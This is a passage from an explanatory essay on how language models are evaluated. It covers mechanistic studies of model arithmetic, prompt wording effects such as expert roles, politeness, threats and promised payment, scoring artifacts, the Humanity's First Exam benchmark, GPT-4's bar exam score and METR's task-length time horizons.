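In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three older models on every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. Inside the models, each number had a position on a straight line that tracks its size and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. For example, the circle of ten records the last digit, and the circle of two records whether the number is even. A circle combined with the line makes a helix.

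To check that the models used the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark copied activity from one sum into another. For example, a researcher could replace a model's activity for 20 in 20 + 35 with activity recorded for 40. If that activity represents the number, the model should become more likely to answer 75. In GPT-J, copying only the part of the activity that fits the helix had most of the effect of copying all of it (7.21 against 8.34 on their scale).

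They conclude that the models add by rotation, like Nanda and colleagues' network. However, they could not isolate the step that does the adding, which combines the helices of the two numbers into the helix of the answer, and they allow that rotation may be only one of several methods in use. Their evidence is therefore stronger on how the models store numbers than on how the models add them. The storage is less exotic than the trigonometry suggests, because decimal notation is also a helix, with a units digit that repeats every ten numbers and a tens digit that repeats every hundred.

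Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had come to a different conclusion about GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models. They found that these models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single procedure. For 226 − 68, one neuron raises the scores of all answers from 150 to 180, and others respond to patterns such as an even first number. No single neuron computes the answer, but their small effects add up to give 158 the highest total score.

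The researchers could match 91% of the most important neurons to rules of this kind. Accuracy was about 95% before they switched off any neurons. When they switched off the neurons for one rule, it fell by an average of 29 points on problems the rule applied to, and by less on other problems. They also followed Pythia-6.9B through training, starting when it first did arithmetic well. The rules built up gradually, and a general method never took over as one had in Nanda and colleagues' network.

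The two accounts of language models conflict less than their titles suggest. If a neuron responds to even numbers, its response repeats every two numbers, so Kantamneni and Tegmark could describe it as reading the circle with period two. Nikankin and colleagues accept that such repeating features matter, but only as part of the mechanism. The remaining dispute is whether the parts amount to a general method.

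Damaging one part of a network can't establish whether it is a patchwork of rules. In a patchwork, damaging one rule should cause errors only on the problems that rule covers, which is roughly what Nikankin and colleagues saw. But a Pizza network also fails selectively. Zhong and colleagues took one that was perfectly accurate and left it with a single circle, and its accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between the two numbers.

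A better test is to use problems well outside the range in which researchers worked out the method. A general method should still work there, or fail in ways that follow from its steps, whereas a patchwork should fail wherever none of its rules apply. Nobody can tell from the published studies of these models which would happen, because both teams used only numbers that fit in a single token. For Llama 3 8B, for instance, those are numbers up to 1,000.

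Another useful test is to swap the numbers. A sound method for addition should treat A + B and B + A alike, but according to *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), some models that were good at ordinary addition did not. The same models did badly when unfamiliar symbols replaced the digits, but this is weaker evidence because decoding new symbols may be a task demand, as it may have been with the scrambled alphabets.

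### Sums with up to a hundred digits

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested leading models of 2025, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on much longer numbers. They wrote 100 sums for each length from 1 to 100 digits and told the models to write only the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most models already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits.

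Two kinds of mistake accounted for 87.9% of Claude's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini's. In a misalignment error, the model adds as though one number had shifted sideways by a few places. In a "close carry" error, it carries a 1 from a column that adds up to only 9, or fails to carry from a column that adds up to 10.

Some of the misalignment seems to come from how models process numbers. GPT-5's software splits digits into groups of three from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. This is a clear example of an auxiliary factor, since the grouping has nothing to do with knowing how to add and a human examiner would be unlikely to notice it in the question.

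The instruction to write just the answer also makes addition harder. Carries move from right to left, but a model writes from left to right, so it may have to work out a carry from the far end before writing the first digit. Few people could add two 50-digit numbers this way. Bie and colleagues tried other prompts but found none that worked significantly better, and they argue that an intelligent system should not depend much on wording when the intention is clear. Running code largely solved the problem for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though it still made errors when it miscopied the result or did not use the code.

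The close carries may also be evidence of the method used. For someone who adds column by column, a total of 10 is no harder than a total of 14. For a system that estimates whether a column reaches ten, totals of 9 and 10 are the hardest because they lie on either side of the boundary. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) fits this explanation, as it found that when language models add, their internal states cluster around the digits 0 to 9, and many errors occur in the zones between clusters.

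Bie and colleagues found that close-carry errors behave largely like independent events, so they accumulate over a long sum. In random sums, about one column in five is a close carry, so a 50-digit sum contains about ten. A model that got 2% of close carries wrong would have an 82% chance of getting all ten right, and a 67% chance of getting all twenty right in a 100-digit sum. This pattern looks more like a general method with one unreliable step than a table of answers, which could not cover numbers this long. The finding doesn't refute Nikankin and colleagues, who studied smaller models on short problems.

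Such networks can also learn column addition. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) trained a small transformer to multiply, with a blank position before each digit of the answer, and the network used the blanks to keep track of carries. The paper suggests that large language models don't carry systematically like this because their training data never forced them to learn how.

### Human thinking as the only yardstick

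One objection to the idea of mechanistic chauvinism is that human thinking is the only standard we have for measuring machines, so it is fair to count a departure from it against a model. Millière and Rathkopf reply that human abilities are only a starting point for research, and they borrow the philosopher Alexandria Boyle's term "investigative kinds" for abilities used in this way. A researcher might check whether a language model carries digits when it adds, find that it uses estimates and last-digit rules instead, and then study which sums those get wrong. Over many rounds of this, the list of abilities may change until it explains the strengths and weaknesses of machines better than a list drawn up for people would.

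Boyle (2023), in *Disagreement & classification in comparative cognitive science*, describes how such disputes get stuck. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that commentators agreed no human would have made. Optimists called the move creative. Sceptics replied that AlphaGo could not cope with even minor variants of Go, and that creativity requires a more general understanding. Optimists could answer that creativity may be confined to one field. Both sides accept the same facts about AlphaGo but disagree about what counts as creativity.

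Boyle proposes asking whether the two abilities belong to the same natural kind, meaning a category that a science needs for its explanations and predictions. Different sciences need different categories, so people may disagree because they have different sciences in mind. On this view, an engineer could put Claude's way of adding in the same category as the schoolbook method if both are accurate over the range that matters, but a psychologist explaining why children forget to carry could not. Boyle also doubts that researchers can escape these disputes by comparing mechanisms instead of abilities, because agreeing on whether two mechanisms are the same can be just as hard. The Clock and the Pizza are an example of this difficulty.

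Addition is a convenient example for Millière and Rathkopf because the right answer to a sum does not depend on human judgement. In letter-string analogies and faux pas stories, the accepted answer is the one that most people prefer or that the test's designers chose. Evaluators can stop requiring the human method on these tasks, but human judgement still partly defines success.

### Human concepts inside the network

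Millière and Rathkopf recommend studying the inside of models to identify methods that are general but unfamiliar, but warn that researchers may project human concepts onto what they find. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their own work, since they defined their rules by patterns that people can recognise. They also note that models that read numbers digit by digit might give different results.

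The risk is greater when the analysis starts from a human procedure. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) starts from the steps of column addition, such as adding two digits and carrying, and claims that small transformers combine the same steps. That may be correct, but a researcher looking for carrying is more likely to report carrying than a procedure that has no name.

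Familiar concepts can also make an orderly method look disordered. Networks can learn both modular addition and modular multiplication, but earlier analyses suggested that their method for multiplication was less interpretable. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the analyses' use of a mathematical tool that suits addition but not multiplication. A more suitable tool showed that the network converts multiplication into addition by treating numbers as powers. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. Some of the separate rules that Nikankin and colleagues found in language models might likewise be parts of one algorithm. To establish that, someone would have to show how the parts combine, a step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find.

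## Prompts that address the model as a person

A person taking a test who reads "translate this sentence" knows that the examiner wants a good translation, but a base model may continue the same words as if they came from a blank worksheet or a weak student's homework. A prompt is therefore also evidence of what kind of document the model is continuing, who is writing it and how skilled that writer is. Researchers have tried to use this by telling models that they are experts, saying please, or promising them money.

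### Prompts that locate a task

The idea goes back to GPT-3, the base model OpenAI released in 2020. Early users noticed that small changes to a prompt could greatly change the quality of the output. Arram Sabeti (2020), in *GPT-3*, concluded that a failure proves only that the prompt didn't work. Others turned this into a general rule that a model's output can show that it has some knowledge but never that it lacks it. Human tests have a similar asymmetry, since someone who can read French may translate a page badly out of boredom, but someone who can't is very unlikely to translate it well by luck.

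Reynolds and McDonell (2021) supported the idea with an experiment in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*. OpenAI had found that GPT-3 did better when the prompt contained solved examples, and many people inferred that it was learning the tasks from them. Reynolds and McDonell argued that the examples mostly indicate which task the model should perform, out of those it can already do. They call this task location. Translation is a good test case because ten sentences are too few to learn French from.

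They tested OpenAI's prompt format and two of their own on Babbage and Curie, two of the smaller GPT-3 models. The "simple colon" prompt has the label "French:" before the sentence and "English:" on the next line. The "master translator" prompt introduces a "masterful French translator" who "flawlessly translates" the phrase. The scores are BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

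| Prompt | Solved examples | Babbage | Curie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's format | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| OpenAI's format | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Simple colon | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Simple colon | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Simple colon | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Master translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

On Curie, the colon prompt with no examples beat OpenAI's format with ten. On Babbage, it scored slightly below that format, but the master translator prompt did not. Adding one example to the colon prompt lowered both models' scores, apparently because they treated the example as part of a continuing story. When OpenAI's format failed without examples, the model had often written another French sentence, or a row of underscores for a student to fill in, instead of a translation. Reynolds and McDonell recommend reporting scores both with and without such failures,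 because these failures show that the prompt did not convey the task.

The experiment covers one pair of languages, and it doesn't show that examples are useless. OpenAI had reported a score of 38.3 with 64 examples for the model that Reynolds and McDonell took to be Curie, higher than any score in the table. Their attempts to reproduce OpenAI's results mostly came out lower than the published figures, and they could not say why. But their experiment shows that OpenAI's score without examples seriously understated how well GPT-3 could translate.

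Reynolds and McDonell recommend an "anthropomorphic approach" to writing prompts, which they distinguish from anthropomorphising the model. Since the model learned from human writing, it helps to ask what a person would write next. But it is a mistake to imagine one particular person, because the model's probabilities cover all the ways that anyone might continue the text. On this view, describing a translator as masterful works by making bad translations less likely, not by encouraging the model. A role should then help a base model more than a chat model, because a base model might otherwise continue in any number of ways.

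### Playing an expert or a two-year-old

*In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues, 2023) tested role prompts on two older chat models, ChatGPT and the openly available Vicuna-13B. The prompts began "If you were a", followed by a role such as "4-year-old" or "ornithologist".

The weak roles had the most striking effects. In one experiment, the researchers asked the models to describe 196 types of car, removed the names, and had an image-recognition system match the descriptions to photographs. The system identified about 4% of the cars when ChatGPT described them as a two-year-old, and 54.9% when it described them as a 20-year-old. ChatGPT had the same knowledge of cars in both cases, but a good imitation of a toddler leaves most of it out, so a low score can result from following the prompt well.

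The age of the role also affected how Vicuna played a gambling game, in which it chose between two options with unknown payouts for ten rounds. Its winnings rose with the role's age up to 20 and did not change significantly between 20 and 60. It explored more in younger roles, and in older roles it more often stuck with the option that had paid better. Psychologists have found a similar difference between children and adults.

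The researchers also gave Vicuna questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. It scored highest in the role of an expert in the question's subject, lower as an expert in a related subject, and lower still as an expert in an unrelated one. But the researchers gave it a role even in the "neutral" condition, such as "student" or "average person", so the comparison cannot show whether the right expert role raised Vicuna's score above what it would get with no role or the other roles lowered it.

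Later studies compare expert roles with no role at all. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) found that every version of the expert role lowered accuracy on MMLU, and that the shortest version lowered it least. The paper attributes this to extra instructions interfering on questions that mainly require facts learned in the first stage of training. Long expert roles helped in five of eight categories of a benchmark of open-ended requests, and a "safety monitor" role made models refuse harmful requests more often.

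*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) tested 38 expert roles on 1,140 open-ended questions. The roles made little difference to overall quality but substantially changed the character of the answers. They helped most with requests for advice, for example in medicine and psychology. Other models graded the answers, and the paper warns that such graders may favour professional-sounding language, so even these gains could partly reflect style.

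*Principled Personas* (2025) argues that a model should ideally show its competence without being told to act as an expert, and that an expert role should at least not make it worse. The MMLU results fail even this weaker standard. It is hard to predict whether a role will raise or lower a score, so a score obtained with a role needs to be compared with one obtained without it.

### Politeness, threats and promises of pay

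Saying please could affect a model's answers even if the model has no feelings, since polite questions may receive better answers in its training text. In the Wharton School's *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested this on two models from 2024, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They asked each of the 198 PhD-level science questions in GPQA Diamond 100 times with each prompt. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another began "I order you to answer the following question".

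A model may answer the same question differently each time, so the researchers used three pass marks. The table shows the percentage of questions each model passed with "I order" minus the percentage it passed with "please", in percentage points.

| Pass mark for a question | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right all 100 times | 0.0 (p = 1.000) | +1.5 (p = 0.316) |
| Right at least 90 times | +3.5 (p = 0.078) | +0.5 (p = 0.809) |
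| Right at least 51 times | +4.0 (p = 0.065) | −6.6 (p = 0.006) |

Only one of the six differences is significant, and it favours politeness, whereas the nearly significant differences for GPT-4o favour giving orders. The pass mark mattered much more than this choice of wording. With the standard prompt, GPT-4o's pass rate was 17.7 percentage points higher when a majority of right answers was enough than when all 100 had to be right. The standard set-up also told the models that they were "a very intelligent assistant", and the researchers found no evidence that removing this compliment noticeably changed average performance.

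On individual questions, however, the wording could make a large difference. One wording scored 61 points higher than the other on one question and 63 points lower on another. Such differences cancelled out over the whole test. Meincke and colleagues could not explain them, but the settings suggest a reason. The software picked the most probable token at each step, so if two answers are almost equally probable, a trivial change in wording can switch most of the 100 runs from one to the other.

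A small study had meanwhile suggested that rude prompts improve accuracy. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) wrote 50 questions in five tones, and GPT-4o scored 80.8% on the very polite versions and 84.8% on the very rude ones. When Dobariya and Kumar (2026) ran a 50-question test again for a longer paper, also called *Mind Your Tone*, the scores were 82.2% and 82.6%, and the gap nearly disappeared. They also tested four models on 570 MMLU questions, ten times each, and added flattery and threats such as "I will destroy you".

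| | Flattery | Very polite | Neutral | Very rude | Threat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 80.8% | 81.0% | 81.3% | 81.2% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.1% | 80.3% | 82.4% | 78.0% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.8% | 90.0% | 89.4% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5% | 72.6% | 70.9% | 67.0% | 64.2% |

Threats helped Gemini 2.5 Flash answer seven or eight more questions correctly out of 570 (p = 0.004) but lowered GPT-5-nano's score by 11 points. The p-value comes from repeated runs on the same questions, so it shows that Gemini's gain is repeatable on those questions, not that it would appear on others. The large losses are harder to dismiss, but both occurred in small, cheap models. GPT-5-nano had scored above 99% in every tone on the 50 questions, which were too easy to reveal its sensitivity.

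Other comparisons of ordinary politeness and rudeness have found little effect on accuracy. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) tested GPT, Gemini and Llama models and found significant effects in only a few humanities subjects, where very rude prompts did worse. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o scored 88.7% with polite prompts and 89.0% with rude ones over ten runs of 570 questions, though the rude prompts reduced the average number of tokens by about 12%, from 1,366 to 1,199. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) found that adding emotional text to prompts also had little effect. Among the human-written additions, encouragement raised accuracy by 2.2% and anger lowered it by 0.1%.

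*Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested promises of money on more recent models. Economists measure human effort by paying people for each correct answer on dull tasks, such as adding numbers or counting zeros in a table. The study gave eight such tasks to 23 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, with 20 runs per task. Some prompts promised payment, some told the model to behave like a human participant, and some did both. Neither the promise nor the instruction had a detectable effect on accuracy.

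Offering money makes sense for people because they usually hold back some effort on a boring task. The null result suggests that these models do not hold back effort, or at least that a promise of money does not change how much they hold back. However, some tasks could not have shown an improvement, since all 23 models already scored 100% on addition.

Incentives can affect the style of an answer even when accuracy stays the same. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) told OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b that it would earn praise either for caution or for confidence. The model hedged more when the prompt rewarded caution. At medium reasoning effort, its accuracy was 62.5% in both conditions. At high effort, it was 79.2% with caution and 66.7% with confidence, a difference of only three answers with 24 runs in each condition.

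### Layout and rigid scoring

Prompt changes that don't describe the person answering can have larger effects. Sclar and colleagues (2023), among others, reported that a prompt's layout could substantially change a model's score. In one case, labelling the answers with numbers instead of letters reversed the ranking of four openly available models on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions unrelated to Chollet's puzzles.

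Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each and scored the answers in two ways. The rigid method compared the probabilities of the listed options or searched the reply for an answer in an expected form. The flexible method asked another language model whether the reply meant the same as the correct answer.

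With rigid scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With flexible scoring, the standard deviation was half a percentage point. Model rankings also became more stable. Hua and colleagues measured this with a correlation that equals 1 if every template ranks the models in the same order. For the four open models on ARC-Challenge, the correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

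For multiple-choice questions, the rigid method measures probabilities directly, which worked well in many of the grammar tests. But here it measures how likely the model is to begin its reply with a certain label, and a model that would explain the right answer in a full sentence may give the correct label a low probability.

Automatic scoring can be less fragile than this. When Hua and colleagues scored a mathematics benchmark with a program that recognises equivalent expressions, the rankings were about as stable as with the flexible method (0.959 and 0.965).

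Wording still matters for hard questions, even with fair marking. When people checked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions received the same verdict under all 12 templates, compared with 52% for GPQA Diamond. This fits what Meincke and colleagues found on GPQA Diamond, where large effects on single questions disappeared in the average.

Format instructions can also change how consistent a model is without changing what it usually answers. Meincke and colleagues removed the line that told the models how to phrase their final answer. The share of questions that GPT-4o got right all 100 times fell by 8.6 percentage points, and GPT-4o mini's fell by 12.1. The share they got right most of the time barely changed. Whether the line appears to matter therefore depends on how strict a pass mark the evaluator uses.

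### What a weak prompt can prove

Elicitation is the choice of prompts, examples, tools and settings used to bring out what a model can do. If A(p) is a model's true accuracy with prompt p, and A\* is the best accuracy that any prompt could achieve, then

A\* ≥ A(p) for every prompt p

A score from a weak prompt is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. Whether that is enough depends on the claim. Belotti and colleagues' main claim is that participants in online experiments could cheaply have a model do these tasks for them. The model's successes are enough to prove this, and better prompts could only strengthen the evidence.

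They also claim, based on the models' failures, that a few tasks still resist automation. The models averaged 25% on small Sudoku puzzles, but the researchers counted any answer as wrong if it took more than 2,048 tokens, including hidden reasoning. GPT-5.2 scored 85% under the same limit, so at least one model could solve most of the puzzles. Some of the others might have solved more with a higher limit.

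To reassure anyone that a model couldn't help with something dangerous, such as a cyberattack, developers and outside evaluators need something close to an upper bound on the model's ability. A low score with a few hastily written prompts does not provide one, because users may spend months after release finding better prompts and tools.

The difference can be large even for fairly recent models. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) compared prompts for labelling texts as offensive. Claude Haiku 4.5's error was 28.9% with a plain instruction, 5.3% with solved examples and 48.4% with an assigned persona. Examples gave the best or joint best results for seven of the eight models tested, both on this task and on judging politeness. The software around a model can make an even bigger difference, as it did in ARC-AGI-3.

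Not all of these gains reveal a hidden ability. From examples of offensive texts, the model may learn what a particular group of people considers offensive, which it could not have known from a plain instruction. In Reynolds and McDonell's terms, such examples both locate the task and teach part of it. A developer worried about misuse may not care about the distinction, because a user could supply the same examples, but it matters more to a scientist who wants to know what the model had already learned.

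Trying many prompts and reporting the best score can also overstate a model's accuracy. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% with each of 12 prompts, and an evaluator tries each prompt on a different set of 198 questions. By chance alone, the best of the 12 scores will average nearly 56%. Using the same questions for every prompt would usually reduce this error but not remove it. The evaluator can avoid it by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and measuring accuracy on another.

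In *Measuring the Machine*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Sydney, Johnson (2026) argues that a prompt helps to create what it measures, rather than revealing fixed answers already in the model. In 2022, Google's LaMDA gave conflicting answers about family depending on whether the question contained "important", "not important" or "unimportant".

This argument is persuasive for opinions. No wording is the right one for revealing what LaMDA really thought of family, so evaluators have no best score to aim for. But a translation or a chemistry answer can be right or wrong by a standard outside the model, so the best accuracy any prompt can achieve is meaningful even if the model constructs each answer only when asked.

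Failures can be evidence that a model lacks an ability, so the early users' rule goes too far if it means they never are. A failure is stronger evidence when people have tried harder to avoid it, just as Nim Chimpsky's lack of syntax was more informative because he had been taught to sign. Suppose a reasonable prompt has a 30% chance of missing an ability that a model has. Five independent prompts would all miss it only about 0.2% of the time. In practice, five prompts from one team are not independent, because they may all share the same mistaken assumption about how a test-taker behaves. Failure on five politely worded variants of one question, all demanding an immediate answer, is much weaker evidence than failure on a smaller set that also includes solved examples, room for written reasoning and a different answer format.

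## Human difficulty as the yardstick: easy questions, exams and task length

People usually judge a machine's results by how hard they would find the task themselves. Failing a question a child could answer looks damning, passing a bar exam looks impressive, and a program that takes an engineer a day looks harder to write than one that takes ten minutes. This works fairly well for judging other people, who mostly find the same things easy. Different things may be easy for a model, so a score based on human difficulty can overstate or understate its ability.

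### Easy questions, sixteen times over

In November 2026 Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. Its name plays on *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a collection of 2,500 questions at the limits of expert knowledge. One of the new questions shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word, in order, separated by semicolons. Another asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them.

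*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 136 families of four questions. Each family has a seed question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt, but averaged only 85.8% on the main measure, which rewards consistency.

According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, a model earns credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on all four attempts. That takes 16 right answers. If each answer is right with probability p and errors are independent, the chance of k right answers in a row is pᵏ:

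| Accuracy on one answer | Four answers all right | Sixteen answers all right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 66% | 19% |
| 97% | 89% | 61% |
| 99% | 96% | 85% |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 98.4% |

A model with 97% accuracy would therefore get four independent answers right only about 89% of the time, and would pass about 61% of the families. The leading models did much better than that. The top-ranked model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on a single attempt. Independent errors at that rate would give about 70% on the strict measure, but Astra scored 92.4%. Its errors must therefore be concentrated in a few families, with most families answered correctly every time.

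Faisal's description of such models as "brilliant once and unreliable twice" fits Astra badly. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can fail most multi-step tasks because its errors accumulate. At 97% accuracy per step, a model would fail most 23-step tasks if its errors were independent. If its errors cluster in weak spots, it could complete much longer tasks that avoid those spots but might fail repeatedly on a task that includes one.

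The strict scores drop quickly lower down the ranking. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7% of the families, and the weakest of the 18 models passed 18.6%. But on the lenient measure, the models Kelly and colleagues show in detail solved between 98.5% and 100% of the families at least once. This suggests that the models have the ability but use it inconsistently, though lucky guesses also raise the lenient score. A model that cannot count the mugs but guesses at random between three, four and five has an 80% chance of being right at least once in four attempts.

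### How the questions were chosen

Kelly and colleagues drew up a list of basic abilities from social-media posts that showed AI models making elementary mistakes. They wrote new seed questions, each meant to test one ability, and kept a question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Reviewers also had to agree that the question was simple to explain, that people could solve it without expertise, and that it had "shock value", meaning a leading model's failure would look absurd beside its other achievements.

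Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered each seed question in the final set correctly. The designers thus selected questions that people get right and models sometimes get wrong, so we cannot tell from the scores how models do on easy questions in general. A test built from questions that are easy for models but that people get wrong would make people look erratic instead.

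The filter against the models was fairly mild. A question that each of the five models answered correctly 95% of the time still had a 64% chance of passing it. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam used a harsher rule, rejecting any question that a leading model could answer at the time, according to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026). GPT-4o's score of 2.7% when the exam came out in early 2025 was partly a result of that rule.

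The human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, lower than the leading models' scores. Perhaps some of them were careless, as people often are with dull questions. We can't tell from one attempt whether people would be more consistent than the models over sixteen. The benchmark shows that models are inconsistent on these questions, but to show that people are steadier, researchers would need to have them answer the same question families repeatedly.

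Each question also probably tests more than one ability. To answer the neon sign question, a solver has to read the words, find the third letter of each, name its colour and put semicolons in the right places. Most adults do all this with so little effort that it seems like one step.

### What the visual errors suggest

Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Misjudging a position, direction or path made up 31% of all errors, and miscounting objects another 23%. Rojas notes that 316 of the 544 questions include an image, so some concentration of errors there is to be expected, but those questions also produced nearly twice as many errors per question as the ones without images.

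Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped far less with visual questions than with text and symbols. This suggests that the models misread the pictures at the start, as models often did when ARC-style puzzles were presented as images. If the models had read the pictures correctly and only needed more processing, extra reasoning should have helped.

This excuses the errors only if the claim is about counting itself. A test of whether a model can count to four should present the objects in a list, because seeing them is an auxiliary factor. But the errors still matter if the model is needed to count boxes in warehouse photographs, because that task includes seeing the boxes.

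### GPT-4 and the bar exam

Professional exams raise the opposite worry, that people will infer too much from a success. An American bar exam, the test for a licence to practise law, hardly checks whether a candidate would notice that a client's letter lacks a date and ask about it. Its construct validity, like that of medical licensing exams, depends on the knowledge it tests being linked to such wider skills, and in a model the two may not be linked.

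In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. Eric Martínez re-examined the claim in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024). The percentile matched figures from February sittings in Illinois, where many of the candidates are people who failed the previous July. Martínez estimated where the same score would fall among other groups:

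| Comparison group | Whole exam | Essays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July candidates | Below the 69th percentile | About the 48th |
| First-time candidates | About the 62nd | About the 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | About the 48th | About the 15th |

Each row compares the same GPT-4 answers with a different group of test-takers. Martínez also questioned how OpenAI arrived at the essay marks, so even the essay percentiles may be too high.

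The correction makes the comparison with human candidates fairer, but an exam score still does not show how well a model would do legal work. Even if GPT-4 had scored at the median of people who passed, we could not conclude that it was as good a lawyer as the median newcomer. The essays are arguably closer to a lawyer's work than the multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4's percentile rank was lowest on them. GPT-4 is long outdated, but a better score from a newer model would not justify that conclusion either.

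The links do sometimes seem to hold for machines. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell quotes a warning that solving problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, would not prove expert mathematical reasoning. The warning was sound, but models did go on to research mathematics. Kelly and colleagues cite AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The evidence of expert ability is this later work, but the Olympiad results would have been a fairly good basis for predicting it.

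IQ tests depend even more heavily on links between abilities. Psychologists can use a short set of puzzles to estimate broader ability because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but that nobody should infer general intelligence from these scores. At best, they write, the puzzles correlate with wider abilities "in one species".

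Researchers can learn whether the same correlation holds among models only by testing many models on many tasks. Some have done so, but their results describe one generation of models and may not apply to the next.

### Task length in human working time

An exam score has no natural unit, and it stops being informative once every model gets full marks. Kwa and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed human working time as a unit in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and had AI agents attempt the same ones. They then fitted a curve to the agents' success rates, which has the form

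P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

This puts a two-minute lookup and a day of debugging on one scale, along with models released years apart. It assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for models. On average that was true of METR's tasks, but working time combines the number of steps in a task with the difficulty of each. A person might need 85 minutes to list the moves for a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, even though every move is trivial, while another 85-minute task might depend on one insight. A model that can write a program would finish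 the Hanoi list almost at once. The neon sign takes a person a few seconds, but some models still get it wrong.

How long a task takes also depends on who does it. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to solve some of METR's own software problems as the people who maintained the code. A model that could solve such a problem in half its attempts would have a horizon of one hour or most of a working day, depending on whom METR had timed.

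The time horizon also depends heavily on the success threshold. Horizons for 80% success were about a fifth as long as those for 50%, or about ten minutes for a model with a 50-minute horizon. Extending a curve through those two points to 99% success gives a horizon of about 15 seconds. The exact number means little so far from the data, but it shows how a model with a long 50% horizon can still be a poor choice for work that nobody checks.

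### Scales normed on the world's population

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, object that METR's human sample is narrow, like nearly all the samples behind claims of "human-level" AI. They also want separate scales for separate abilities, since a single measure of time cannot show whether a model is weak at reasoning or short of knowledge. Their proposal defines the difficulty of a question by the share p of the world's population that would answer it correctly:

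L = −log_B(p)

If the base B is 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a thousand can answer is at level 3. The base makes a large difference at high levels. Level 5, for example, means one person in 100,000 if B is 10, but one in 1,024 if B is 4. Earlier work had assumed a base of 10 for every ability, so level 3 in one ability might have been much rarer than level 3 in another. Romero and colleagues estimate the base separately for each of 18 kinds of ability and knowledge.

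Nobody has given these questions to a representative sample of humanity, so the researchers start with published results from tests such as PISA, which compares 15-year-olds across countries. They give a language model the question, the share of the sample that got it right and a description of the sample, and ask it to estimate the share of the world's population that would get it right. They instruct it to allow for age, schooling, forgetting, health and language.

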